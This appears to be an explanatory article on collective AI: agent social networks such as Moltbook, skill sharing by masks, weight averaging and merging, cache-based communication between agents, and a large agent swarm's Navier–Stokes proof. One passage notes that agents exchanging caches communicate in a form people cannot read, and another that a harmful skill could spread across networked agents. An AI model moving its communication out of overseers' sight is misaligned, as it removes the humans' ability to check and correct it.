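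The number of people behind the agents is uncertain, partly because an agent did not have to be linked to a human operator. On 31 January, researchers disclosed that the site had left its database open. The leak exposed 1.5 million agents' access keys but only 35,000 email addresses, according to a security notice in LampLighter's *A Social Media Network Exclusively for AI Agents* (2026), a post on the forum Drudge Retort. That is about 43 keys per address, so if most owners had left an address, fairly few people ran a very large number of agents.

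It is also unclear how much of the activity people steered. An access key shows that a program connected to the site, but not who chose its words. *Form Without Function* (2026) provides indirect evidence by analysing how the agents' instructions affected their behaviour. When strict limits in the instructions changed, behaviour across the site changed overnight, but the agents largely ignored softer advice. The amount of posting, commenting, voting and spam depended on the instructions, so much of what looked like social life followed from them even when nobody dictated a post. The agents' flattering tone and uniform vocabulary did not depend on the instructions and probably came from the underlying models.

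### Did the agents influence one another?

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, made the most detailed attempt to find out. They collected 290,251 posts and about 1.8 million comments from the site's first twelve days, then converted each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning so they could measure how similar any two posts were.

One test was whether agents learned from votes. The researchers took ten consecutive posts by an agent, picked out the three most popular and the three least popular, and checked whether the agent's next ten posts moved towards the first group and away from the second. The score was

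net progress = (change in distance from unpopular posts) − (change in distance from popular posts)

An agent whose posts moved 0.05 closer to its popular ones and 0.02 further from its unpopular ones would score 0.02 − (−0.05) = 0.07. The actual scores centred on zero and looked almost the same when the researchers shuffled the votes at random.

This is good evidence that votes did not shape what agents wrote, but not that agents can't learn from feedback. According to *Form Without Function*, votes on Moltbook carried little information, so agents may have lost little by ignoring them.

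Li and colleagues also tested whether an agent's posts became more like a post it had commented on. They compared the agent's 20 posts before the comment with the 20 after it, using posts it had not commented on as a baseline, and again found no measurable effect. But full windows of that size require 40 posts from one agent in under two weeks, and the average author wrote only seven or eight. The test therefore describes the most prolific posters, who may well have been the most automated.

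Some of them certainly behaved that way. The busiest commenter wrote 166,624 comments, or one every six seconds for twelve days. The top three accounts wrote about a quarter of all the comments in the dataset, so the number of messages is a poor measure of how much anyone is learning from them.

The agents did not converge on common views either. Individual posts remained very different from one another. The average content of a day's posts soon became almost identical from one day to the next, but an average over thousands of posts will be steady whenever the mix of topics is steady, whether or not the agents agree. Agents with at least ten posts changed only modestly over time, each in its own direction, and were as likely to move away from the average as towards it.

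To look for a shared memory, Li and colleagues published 45 posts asking for the most influential agents or the most notable posts. Only 15 got comments, five of those got comments that named an account or a post, and only one got valid names. Even those recommendations disagreed. A human community of this size could probably have named some celebrities. But many agents may never have seen the question, since only a third of these posts received comments, compared with 81% of posts on the site. The better evidence against a shared memory is that the accounts at the centre of the network kept changing from day to day, so none stayed prominent long enough to become common knowledge.

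### Evidence of influence

Two other studies found more social behavior. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month. Agents posted more after one of their posts received many upvotes, and their later posts drifted from the character they claimed to have. They also converged on the norms of particular communities, objected when others broke them, and became more hostile in threads that began with hostile posts.

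These findings conflict with those of Li and colleagues less than they seem to. An agent can post more without changing what it posts about, and it can drift from its stated character without drifting towards whatever was popular. Hostility spread within threads, where an agent can read the earlier comments before it replies, whereas Li and colleagues looked for effects on an agent's later posts. Quite possibly the agents responded to whatever text was in front of them and retained little of it. The convergence on norms is the strongest evidence of lasting influence, although agents that share a model and similar instructions might arrive at the same norms separately.

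De Marzo and colleagues found that activity on Moltbook had many of the statistical patterns of human communities. For example, a few posts received most of the attention, and interest in a post faded with time. Unlike in human communities, upvotes grew more slowly than the size of the discussion. The similarities are weak evidence of a society, since a site that shows popular posts first will concentrate attention on them even if its members learn nothing from one another.

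Li and colleagues' data show that the number of agents taking part in a day's discussions fell after the initial rush, from 23,262 on 4 February to 8,420 four days later. But the site kept running, and the dataset of more than 4 million posts, from a revision in October 2026, is about fourteen times as large as theirs. None of these studies shows any sign that the network became a single intelligence as it grew.

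### Connection without a common task

Moltbook had much of what the global brain hypothesis calls for. Its members could all reach one another almost instantly, and everything they wrote stayed where others could build on it. Wikipedia has the same features, and its editors produced an encyclopaedia. The difference is probably that Wikipedia's editors work on a shared product. An editor who finds an error in an article can fix it, and the next editor starts from the corrected version. A comment on Moltbook usually left nothing to finish, so the next agent had no reason to take account of it.

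One episode supports this explanation. Li and colleagues saw thousands of posts in which agents created tokens resembling memecoins, a kind of joke cryptocurrency. Once there was a reward for a particular kind of post, many agents quickly began writing it, although they had no more connections than before. The reward was enough to make them act alike even though each agent could collect it separately and they had no common task.

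The missing task is only one possible explanation, since *Form Without Function* also cites the lack of persistent memory and social motives as causes. Separating these explanations would require giving the same agents, on the same site, a problem they could only solve together.

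## Machines that copy what they learn into one another

The agents on Moltbook could read everything the others wrote, but they seem to have retained little of it. A machine could share knowledge more directly by copying what it has learned into another machine. In *A collective AI via lifelong learning and sharing at the edge*, Soltoggio, Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues (2024) proposed networks of machines that work this way. Each machine would keep learning from its own data, on its own device, for as long as it ran, and would pass on what the others needed. For example, if one machine worked out a defence against a new cyberattack, the rest of the network could soon have it.

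Andrea Soltoggio, who led the work, predicted in a Loughborough University announcement that today's large models, which neither share knowledge nor keep learning, "will not survive". That prediction has not come true so far. Researchers have tried several ways of moving knowledge between machines, and some work much better than others.

### Skills stored as masks

A neural network usually overwrites old skills when it learns new ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The experiments behind Soltoggio's proposal avoid this by giving every agent the same network of random weights, which never change. For each task, an agent learns only a mask, which determines which weights to switch off. It learns the mask through reinforcement learning, finding out by trial and error which actions earn a reward.

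Suppose three of the weights are 0.8, −0.5 and 0.3. The agent learns a score for each, say 2.1, −0.7 and 0.4. A positive score counts as 1 and any other score as 0, so the mask is 1, 0, 1 and the network runs with the weights 0.8, 0 and 0.3. Training adjusts the scores until the remaining connections produce good behaviour. The next task gets its own mask, which leaves the first one intact. *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Modulating Masks* (Ben-Iwhiwhu, 2022) adapted this method to reinforcement learning and found that an agent could combine old masks to solve tasks whose rewards were too rare for it to learn them from scratch.

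A mask holds one skill and nothing else, so an agent can give it to any other agent with the same network. Nath, Peridis and colleagues (2023), in *Sharing Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Knowledge via Modulating Masks*, designed a way to do this without a central coordinator:

1. An agent sends all the others the number of its current task and its recent score.
2. Any agent that has seen the task and scores at least 10% better replies with its own score.
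3. The first agent asks the best of these for its mask.
4. That agent sends the mask, and the first agent continues training from there.

The researchers compared groups of one, four and twelve agents on 16 navigation tasks. Early in training, groups of *n* agents scored close to *n* times as much as the single agent. The lead then shrank because the single agent slowly learned the tasks too. Groups of *n* agents reached most target scores above about 30% of the maximum more than *n* times as fast as the single agent. Twelve agents use twelve times as much computation as one in the same time, so they reduce the total computation needed to reach a score only if they get there more than twelve times as fast.

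With only three tasks, the agents had less to share, and the speed-up was smaller. But the group of twelve avoided the poor strategies that the single agent and the group of four got stuck on.

The experiments also bear on the coordination objection. Each agent queries every other agent, so the number of queries grows with the square of the group's size. Twelve agents send 132 queries per round, and 1,000 would send 999,000. The queries are tiny, though, and few lead to a transfer. On average, an agent sent about 2,706 queries and received 28 masks. When the researchers blocked about 95% of the queries, the average agent still received 16 masks, and the group performed almost as well.

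The setting was artificial. Apart from one demonstration with four agents in two countries, all the agents ran on a single server, and an outside source told each agent which task it was facing.

### Choosing what to copy

A later system, MOSAIC, lets agents work out for themselves whose skills are relevant. In *Policy Search, Retrieval, and Composition via Task Similarity in Collaborative Agentic Systems* (Nath, Peridis and colleagues, 2025), each agent summarises its recent experience as a list of numbers. It imports another agent's mask only if that agent has a similar list and is performing better. It then learns how much weight to give each imported mask.

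They tested this with 28 agents, each with its own task, from four unrelated families of tasks with seven levels of difficulty each. At the hardest level, random behaviour earned a reward less than once in a hundred million attempts. Isolated agents failed on 18 of the 28 tasks on average, and connected agents on only two. The agents with easy tasks succeeded first, and the others built on their masks. This is good evidence for a strict yes to the first of the three questions, since the connected agents solved tasks that the same program failed to learn alone. On 14 grid-navigation tasks, however, sharing raised the total score only from 10.78 to 11.67.

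A single agent may be able to make the same progress if it is given the tasks one after another. In *How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation*, Nath, D'Souza and colleagues (2026) tested a learner that chooses among its own earlier masks. On a series of 28 tasks of this kind, it averaged 0.94 out of 1 over the course of training, compared with 0.81 for MOSAIC's selection method and 0.22 for learning each task from scratch. So the benefit seems to come mainly from having relevant skills to reuse. A group can build up those skills faster because its members learn different ones at the same time.

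### Averaging what everyone has learned

Federated averaging combines what many machines have learned into one model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, developed it at Google for phones, which hold photos and messages that people may not want to upload. A server sends the current model to a random selection of phones. Each phone trains the model on its own data and returns the new weights, and the server averages them:

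*w* = (*n*₁/*n*)*w*₁ + (*n*₂/*n*)*w*₂ + …

Here *w*₁ is the value the first phone returns for a weight, *n*₁ is the number of examples on that phone, and *n* is the total number of examples on all the selected phones.

Suppose two agents start with a weight of 0.50. The first trains on 300 examples and moves it to 0.70, while the second trains on 100 examples and moves it to 0.30. The server averages the two values in proportion to the number of examples, so the new weight is 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.60. It does the same for every other weight, and both agents start the next round from the result. Both now have a model that reflects all 400 examples, although neither has seen the other's data.

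This works because the agents start each round from the same model. McMahan's team trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images. Averaging the two networks' weights gave a clearly better model than either network if they had started from the same random weights, but a much worse one if they had started from different weights.

One reason averaging two networks can fail is that they can do the same job with their parts in a different order. Suppose two networks each compute *x*₁ − *x*₂ using two internal units. In the first, unit 1 holds *x*₁, unit 2 holds *x*₂, and the output is unit 1 minus unit 2. In the second, the units swap roles, and the output is unit 2 minus unit 1. If we average the two networks, both units hold (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2, and each unit's link to the output is the average of +1 and −1, which is 0. The averaged network therefore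 outputs 0 whatever the inputs are.

Federated averaging also needs a server. CollEdge, an EU-funded project listed in the research database CORDIS, aims to replace the server with devices that organise themselves.

### Merging specialists

Even models with the same starting point can damage each other if they have learned different things. To merge two specialists, researchers usually subtract the starting weights from each, average the two sets of changes, and add the result back to the starting model. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, measure what this loses. For each weight, the loss is the average of the squared changes minus the square of the average change, which is the variance between the specialists:

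| Change in A | Change in B | Average change | Average of squares | Square of average | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +2 | +2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| +2 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| +2 | 0 | +1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, the specialists cancel each other out. In the third, they do not conflict, but A's change is halved.

The damage from merging can be severe. On GSM8K, a test of school maths problems, a maths specialist scored 84.4% and a code specialist 81.8%, but their plain merge scored 22.0%. On a standard programming test, the merge scored 13.4% and the code specialist 59.8%. Seven of the 22 merges that Lee and colleagues examined performed well below the model the specialists started from.

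*USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, describes the main methods meant to reduce these conflicts. One drops the small changes and settles cases where specialists push a weight in opposite directions. Another drops a large random share of the changes and scales up the rest. The paper's own method shapes the changes while each specialist is still in training. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that even methods that handle conflicts require a shared starting point.

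Lee and colleagues average first, then remove the small changes and shrink the others, more strongly in the layers where the specialists disagree most. This raised the merged model's scores to 81.4% on GSM8K and 51.2% on the programming test. But on a harder maths test it scored only 30.2%, below both the maths specialist (53.6%) and the code specialist (41.4%). The repair prevents a collapse and keeps performance close to the starting model's, but it does not produce one model that matches each specialist at its own skill.

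Ordinary tests can also miss the damage. *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* (Zhu, Li and Cai, 2026) reports that one pair of skills interfered clearly more than another on programming requests but not on maths problems. When the researchers put the same programming requests into the format used in training, the gap between the pairs fell from 6.9 percentage points to 0.3. A merged model might therefore pass its tests and still behave badly when people phrase their requests differently.

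### Sharing internal states

Language models can also share their work in progress. As a model reads, each of its layers stores numbers about every token, which the model uses when it writes. These stored numbers, called the KV cache, work as a kind of short-term memory. Normally an agent has to write out its reasoning as text, and the next agent has to process that text from the beginning.

*Agent Primitives* (2026) describes how agents can communicate without exchanging text. The system joins agent A's cache to the cache of agent B's instructions and renumbers the positions so that they form one sequence. B then continues roughly as if it had read everything itself. Copies of one model can do this directly, but different models generally need a learned translation, as *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) explains. *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language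 Models* (2026) presents one that writes into the receiver's cache without altering either model.

The survey *Beyond tokens* (2026) covers 18 methods for exchanging internal states, several of them from 2025. According to *KVMARK* (2026), agents that pass on caches are consistently more accurate in tests of maths, common sense and programming than agents that pass on text, and they need no extra training. *KVMARK* also describes a technique that keeps only 10–20% of the cache's positions, which makes the transfer much smaller.

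Agents could plausibly communicate better by sharing caches than by sharing text, since text leaves out whatever the sender did not write down. But according to *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026), deployed agents still exchange only text because it is the only form that every model can use. Sharing a cache also leaves the receiver's weights unchanged, so the receiver gets the sender's current work but no lasting skill.

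Caches strengthen the control objection too. People can read the messages that agents send one another, but they can't read a cache, which is billions of numbers. *KVMARK* is about detecting tampering with a cache in transit, and other researchers are trying to stop receivers from recovering private information from a cache. Text can also be false or contain private information, but a person can check it.

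### What each channel costs

These channels differ enormously in how much data they send. The figures in the table are for a model with one trillion 16-bit weights and a link that carries 10 gigabits per second. The cache is for a text of 10,000 tokens, in a model with 80 layers that each store 2,048 numbers per token. The adapter is a small add-on used in place of a full set of changed weights. It replaces each block of 10,000 × 10,000 changes with two thin blocks of 10,000 × 16, which together hold 0.32% as many numbers.

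| What one agent sends | Size | Transfer time |
|---|---|---|
| Message of 1,000 words | about 6 kilobytes | 5 microseconds |
| Cache for 10,000 tokens | 3.3 gigabytes | 2.6 seconds |
| Adapter | 6.4 gigabytes | 5 seconds |
| Mask, one bit per weight | 125 gigabytes | 100 seconds |
| All the weights | 2 terabytes | 27 minutes |

Over long distances, the delay before a message arrives comes on top of these times.

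Twenty-seven minutes is far too slow for conversation but extremely fast for teaching. A group could therefore coordinate from moment to moment through text or caches, and update its weights perhaps once a day. Text also has the advantage that agents can leave it in a shared store for everyone.

A cache is tens of thousands of times larger than the text it represents, and a copy of the same model could rebuild the cache by processing that text. Sending the cache saves the receiver that processing, but it adds information only if the cache contains something the sender never wrote out as text.

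### A company that learns as one

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who often interviews AI researchers, argued in *What Fully Automated Firms Will Look Like* (2025) that people underestimate the collective advantages of digital workers. A company could make a thousand copies of its best AI worker, including its skills, which it cannot do with an outstanding human engineer. Human firms also lose knowledge whenever one person passes it to another. In Patel's automated firm, copies of a central manager could oversee every part of the business and combine what they learned, and from outside the firm would look like a single intelligence.

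The claim about copying is convincing, since sending even a very large model takes under half an hour. Merging what the copies learn is much harder. Suppose a firm runs a thousand copies of a model, and each spends a month with a different client. Averaging their weights may cancel out much of what they learned. The firm could instead train one model on the records of all thousand, which avoids this problem but costs more and takes longer. Or the copies could write notes for one another, as human employees do. Such a firm could still learn much faster than a human one, but combining its copies' knowledge would be harder than the word "merge" suggests.

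### Cisco's Internet of Cognition

Cisco wants to connect agents from different companies in what it calls an "Internet of Cognition". Its white paper, *Scaling Out Superintelligence* (Pandey, 2026), presents the plan as a route to distributed superintelligence. Cisco sells networking equipment, so it would presumably benefit if agents needed more networking.

The paper compares today's agents to early humans, whose inventions often died with them because they could not explain complex ideas. If a sales agent works out how to handle a difficult negotiation, other agents in the same company still start from scratch. Pandey proposes three layers to change this:

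- **Protocols** would let agents agree on a goal. Closely connected agents could exchange raw internal states, agents on slower links could exchange compressed ones, and agents from different companies could use words or formal logic that people can check.
- **A "cognition fabric"** would be a shared store with rules about who may read and change what.
- **"Cognition engines"** would help agents reason together or enforce limits on cost, security and legal compliance.

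Existing systems are more basic. The Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools, and the Agent2Agent protocol lets them send messages to one another. A project called AGNTCY helps agents find and identify each other, carries their messages, and lets people monitor them. These are useful, but Pandey acknowledges that they don't give agents a shared understanding. The white paper reports no tests of the three new layers, and its main example, in which agents and a human architect design a satellite network, is only an illustration.

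A shared protocol would not necessarily give the agents the same aims. For example, agents for a hotel, an airline and a car rental company might plan a customer's holiday together. Each company would still want a larger share of the customer's budget, so the result would be closer to a market than to a group agent.

### Does sharing destroy diversity?

A group often does better than its members because they make different mistakes. If the members share everything they learn, they may become so similar that this advantage disappears.

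When a group averages its members' numerical estimates, the squared error of that average exactly equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates. Suppose the right answer is 100 and two agents answer 90 and 120. Their squared errors are 100 and 400, which average 250, and the variance of their answers is 225. The group's answer is 105, with a squared error of 25, which is 250 − 225. If both agents were copies that answered 90, the variance would be zero and the second agent would not reduce the error.

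Lee and colleagues point out that their measure of the damage done by merging applies this same identity to weights. Differences between members therefore help when a group averages their answers but hurt when it averages their weights. This is a reason to keep specialists separate if the group is to benefit from them.

Agents can share skills without going that far. An agent that receives a mask can keep its own, and a group can store all its specialists and copy a skill only where someone needs it. Selective sharing also worked better in the MOSAIC experiment, where the total score fell from 26.0 to 20.1 when agents stopped checking whether a skill came from a similar task. But that drop probably reflects interference from irrelevant skills, so it does not show how valuable diversity is.

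Identical copies can still contribute different evidence, but they are likely to share blind spots. If their common model has a flaw, copies that check one another's work may all miss it.

Soltoggio and colleagues worry that a harmful skill could reach many agents before people had time to react, and that deleting it from some agents would not remove it from the rest. They suggest that agents test what they receive before using it. They also want each agent to keep its own goals, which Soltoggio describes as a "democracy of AI agents". That would preserve variety and make it harder for one bad goal to dominate, but it would also make the network less like a single superintelligence, because agents that share all their skills could still use them against one another.

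## Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

In September 2026, about 10,000 agents running on one unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about the motion of fluids. They shared their findings by messaging one another, which is the simplest way for agents to share anything. The result is major, but it is hard to tell how much of it came from having so many agents.

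### What the agents proved

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, which they treat as continuous rather than as a collection of molecules. For a fluid of constant density, they are

∂**u**/∂*t* + (**u**·∇)**u** = ν∇²**u** − ∇*p* + **f**, with ∇·**u** = 0

Here **u** is the velocity at each point, *p* is the pressure (divided by the density), ν is the viscosity and **f** is any outside force. The left-hand side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid as it moves. The viscosity term evens out differences in velocity, and the second equation means the fluid cannot be compressed.

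Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed at some point within a finite time, despite its viscosity. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. A vortex forms, then narrows and stretches, spinning at a speed that grows without limit even though its total energy stays finite.

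Making the fluid's speed become infinite would be easy with an infinite force. For any motion of the fluid, rearranging the equation gives the force that would produce it. The hard part is finding a motion whose speed becomes infinite while the other terms in the equation cancel so precisely that the remaining force stays smooth. The official problem allows such a force, so the proof settles it, but the proof doesn't cover a fluid with no outside force.

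People had already developed much of the strategy. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the proof relies heavily on work by the Madrid mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had built singular solutions, in which the speed becomes infinite, by combining an infinite series of well-behaved layers. The remaining obstacle was that the layers' combined force was not smooth. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they presumably had access to the pair's papers.

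Credit for the result is disputed. Scientific American reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University alleges that OpenAI adopted a method he and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were already using. OpenAI denies having seen their work before its release but cannot rule out that data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

### What people decided

OpenAI had been training a new model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and decided to try the new model on all the open ones, along with a few other problems. They divided the agents into groups. Agents could run code and send messages only to others in their own group.

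The researchers also decided which version of a problem each group worked on. For Navier–Stokes, they told some groups to prove that the motion always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. The swarm therefore never had to agree on which answer was more likely.

One of the easier problems concerned the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations with the viscosity ν set to zero. Nearly 100 agents worked on these for about 50 hours and proved that a singularity can form, even with no outside force. This surprised the researchers, who concluded that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising of the big problems. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution to start from. When a further-trained version of the model became available mid-run, they switched the agents to it.

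They also encouraged the groups to try different approaches. After a while, they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group, and shared these with other groups in new prompts. The group that found the proof had received insights from other groups in this way. It finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language that can check every step.

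So the agents did the mathematics, but people did most of the management. Scouts in a bee swarm shift support from one site to another themselves, whereas here people noticed that one line of work was going well and moved the agents to it. That decision looks like the act of a group agent in List's sense, with a goal and beliefs about which problem was promising, but the group agent was OpenAI rather than the swarm.

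The agents in each group shared a goal because people had given them one. The discursive dilemma was less of a problem because Lean accepts or rejects a proof regardless of how many agents believe it. Most questions a superintelligence would have to answer, such as what a government should do about a recession, have no such checker.

### Three messages an hour

OpenAI published totals for the whole effort and for Navier–Stokes alone. The Navier–Stokes totals give a rough picture of how closely the agents worked together:

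| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per agent | 2.7 million ÷ 10,000 | 270 |
| Messages per agent per hour | 270 ÷ 88 | about 3 |
| Tokens written per agent | 130 billion ÷ 10,000 | 13 million |
| Tokens written per message sent | 130 billion ÷ 2.7 million | about 48,000 |

The first three figures assume that 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, which is unlikely, since people moved many of them to the problem partway through. Agents that worked for less time must have sent messages more often than three times an hour. The last figure doesn't depend on this assumption, and means that the agents wrote about a short novel's worth of text for every message.

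This suggests a fairly loose group, more like researchers who email one another than like parts of one brain. The agents on the other problems were even looser. They sent 2.2 million messages and wrote 170 billion tokens, or about one message for every 77,000 tokens.

A few messages could still have a large effect if every agent read them, but that is unlikely in a group this large. If every message had gone to every agent, each agent would have received about eight or nine a second. Assuming 200 tokens per message, each agent would have received 540 million tokens in total, over 40 times as many as the average agent wrote. Most messages therefore probably reached only a few agents, or most agents ignored them. OpenAI did not say how long the messages were or who received them.

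Agents seem to have learned from one another through messages within a group and through summaries that people had Codex write for other groups. All the agents also received an improved model during the run, but the improvement came from OpenAI's training rather than from one agent copying its skills to the rest. In Bostrom's terms, the swarm looks like a loosely integrated collective intelligence and is far from a unified intellect.

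### Naam's objection

Six weeks after the announcement, the futurist Naam (2026) argued in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that the main benefit of large swarms is solving many problems sooner. On harder problems, the gains from adding agents shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He concluded that even millions or billions of copies of today's models would be unlikely to make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems unless agents become much better at dividing up work.

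One of his figures comes from research inside OpenAI, where the average researcher used 124 times as many tokens as before but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. Tokens per experiment therefore rose about 78-fold. If each tenfold increase in tokens had the same proportional effect, it would bring roughly 25% more experiments.

This figure is weaker evidence against swarms than it looks. It measures tokens, which a company can use on a few agents that think for a long time as easily as on many agents. The number of experiments may also have depended on how many chips were free to run them, and the experiments may have become larger or better.

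For more direct evidence, Naam compares two curves. One shows how performance on harder problems rose with the number of agents in real experiments. The other shows the gains researchers have assumed when predicting that AI research by AI will lead to an intelligence explosion, or runaway increase in AI capabilities. The measured gains are far lower. He sets each curve's gain from one agent to ten as one unit, then extends both curves to a billion agents, where they differ by orders of magnitude.

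Any forecast for much larger swarms depends heavily on the shape of the curve. If every tenfold increase in agents adds one unit of performance, 100 agents gain two units over one agent and a billion gain nine. If performance instead grows with the square root of the number of agents, and the first tenfold increase still adds one unit, 100 agents gain about four units and a billion gain about 14,600. Two curves that differ by a factor of two at 100 agents can therefore differ by a factor of 1,600 at a billion. Naam acknowledges that there is less experimental data than he would like, which is a serious problem for both optimists and pessimists who extrapolate this far.

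His distinction between speed and harder problems is still useful. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) makes a similar one in a simulation where agents work through a network of steps, some of which have to wait for others. Chai scores each run on the share of steps the agents finish and on the value of the best step they find. The second score can rise very slowly as the number of attempts grows. If the quality of attempts follows a bell curve, for example, the best of 10 attempts is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 10,000 is 3.9 above, so a thousand times as much work gives a best result only about two and a half times as far above average.

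### When more attempts help

The simplest way to use many agents is to have them all try the same problem separately and stop when one succeeds. If each agent has a probability *p* of success, and the attempts are independent, then the probability that at least one of *n* agents succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The term in brackets is the chance that one agent fails, and raising it to the power *n* gives the chance that all *n* agents fail. With *p* = 0.001, the chance that at least one agent succeeds is 9.5% for 100 agents and 63% for 1,000, and with 10,000 agents a success is almost certain.

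The same formula shows why the gains shrink. An even chance of success takes about 0.69/*p* agents, so a problem that is ten times harder, with a *p* of 0.0001 instead of 0.001, needs roughly 7,000 agents instead of 700. If *p* is zero because the model cannot have the necessary idea, no number of agents helps. This is the strongest version of Naam's argument, although nobody knows how many important problems have a *p* of zero for a given model.

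Independence is also a generous assumption for copies of one model. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model has a blind spot that stops every copy from solving the problem. If it has no blind spot, each copy has a 0.2% chance of success. A single agent's overall chance is still 0.1%, but large groups do much worse than before:

| Agents | Success if attempts are independent | Success with a possible shared blind spot |
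|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 43% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 50% |

The two columns are almost the same at 100 agents, so a small experiment would hardly detect the difference. Beyond a few thousand agents, further copies add almost nothing, and the only way to improve is to make the agents less alike. OpenAI therefore had good reason to give its groups different versions of the problem and encourage different approaches. But different instructions may not remove a blind spot that comes from the model itself.

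The formula also leaves out communication, which can greatly change the result. Suppose a proof needs two ideas, and each agent has one chance in 1,000 of finding each idea. An agent then has one chance in a million of finding both, so 10,000 agents that never communicate succeed about 1% of the time. If the agent that finds the first idea tells the others, they can all look for the second, and the group almost always succeeds.

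This only works if the agents can recognise the first idea as useful before they have the second. That is often difficult in research, but in OpenAI's run the Euler result was a complete theorem about a closely related problem, so its value was obvious. Giving it to thousands of agents may have helped more than adding several thousand agents would have.

### Controlled studies of adding agents

The most thorough comparison of teams and single agents is by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a study from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They tested nine models from three companies on six kinds of task, in 260 combinations of model, task and design. Each model worked either alone or in one of four kinds of team:

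- **Independent** agents worked separately, and a final step joined their answers together without comparing them.
- **Centralised** teams had a coordinator that handed out tasks and checked the results.
- **Decentralised** teams had no coordinator, and every agent exchanged messages with every other.
- **Hybrid** teams had a coordinator and some direct messages between members.

The teams had the same total budget of computation as the single agent, so they could not win simply by doing more work. The results depended heavily on the task:

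| Task | Single agent's success rate | Relative change, worst to best team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| System administration and similar | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

On average, working in a team made almost no difference (−0.3%). Teams did well at financial analysis because the work divides naturally. One agent can read the news about a company while another reads its filings and a third looks at its operations. The Minecraft tasks don't divide this way. To make a stone wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, puts the stone in place and crafts the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe and the inventory to separate agents, although looking up a recipe takes one step and every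 agent could already see the inventory. The agents then used up their budget on messages about a job that one of them could have finished.

Kim and colleagues also estimate that extra agents tend to worsen performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, because there is less left to gain and coordination still requires as much overhead. This threshold is at best a rough guide. The decentralised team did slightly better than a single agent on office tasks, where the single agent's success rate was already well above 45%, and the centralised team did much worse on system administration, where the single agent's rate was well below it. Their statistical model accounts for only about 37% of the variation in performance on new data, although it correctly predicted the best design for 87% of held-out cases.

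Checking also mattered, because independent agents repeated one another's mistakes with nobody to catch them. By one measure, based on the extra work errors caused, independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. The effect on final results was far smaller, as teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as the single agent.

None of these teams had more than four agents, so the study is weak evidence about how 10,000 would perform. It also tests whether splitting a fixed budget among agents helps, whereas the usual reason to build a swarm is to spend a much larger budget.

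Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, is about that second situation. A lead agent plans a search and sends other agents, often three to five at a time, to look into different parts of it. On Anthropic's own test of research questions, the system scored 90.2% higher than a single agent that used the same model as the lead agent. When asked to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the system divided the companies among its agents and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly and failed.

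But the team also used far more tokens. Anthropic reports that agents typically use about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and teams about 15 times as many, which is nearly four times as many as a lone agent. In a separate analysis of performance on a test of hard web searches, token use alone explained 80% of the variation. Much of a team's benefit may therefore come from letting a system use more tokens than one agent can put to good use. When Kim and colleagues kept the budget equal on web research, the best team gained only 9%.

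Anthropic found that teams were a poor choice for tasks where the agents all need the same information or depend on one another's work, and it counted most programming among these. In early versions of its system, a lead agent might start 50 others for a simple question, and agents distracted one another with too many updates.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) gives some idea of how quickly coordination overhead rises. The study varied the number of agents that built web applications together. The number of tokens used per agent fell until the team reached about eight agents, then rose, so beyond that point doubling the team more than doubled total token use. A team of 20 might still produce a better application or finish sooner, but the result suggests that 10,000 agents would use tokens very inefficiently to build a website.

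### Replies to Naam

Some replies accept that the gains shrink but dispute how much this matters. The economics writer Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, writes in his introduction that the underlying models are still improving steadily and impressively, with or without swarms. A swarm of a million weak agents may never get far, but it would benefit from every improvement in its underlying model.

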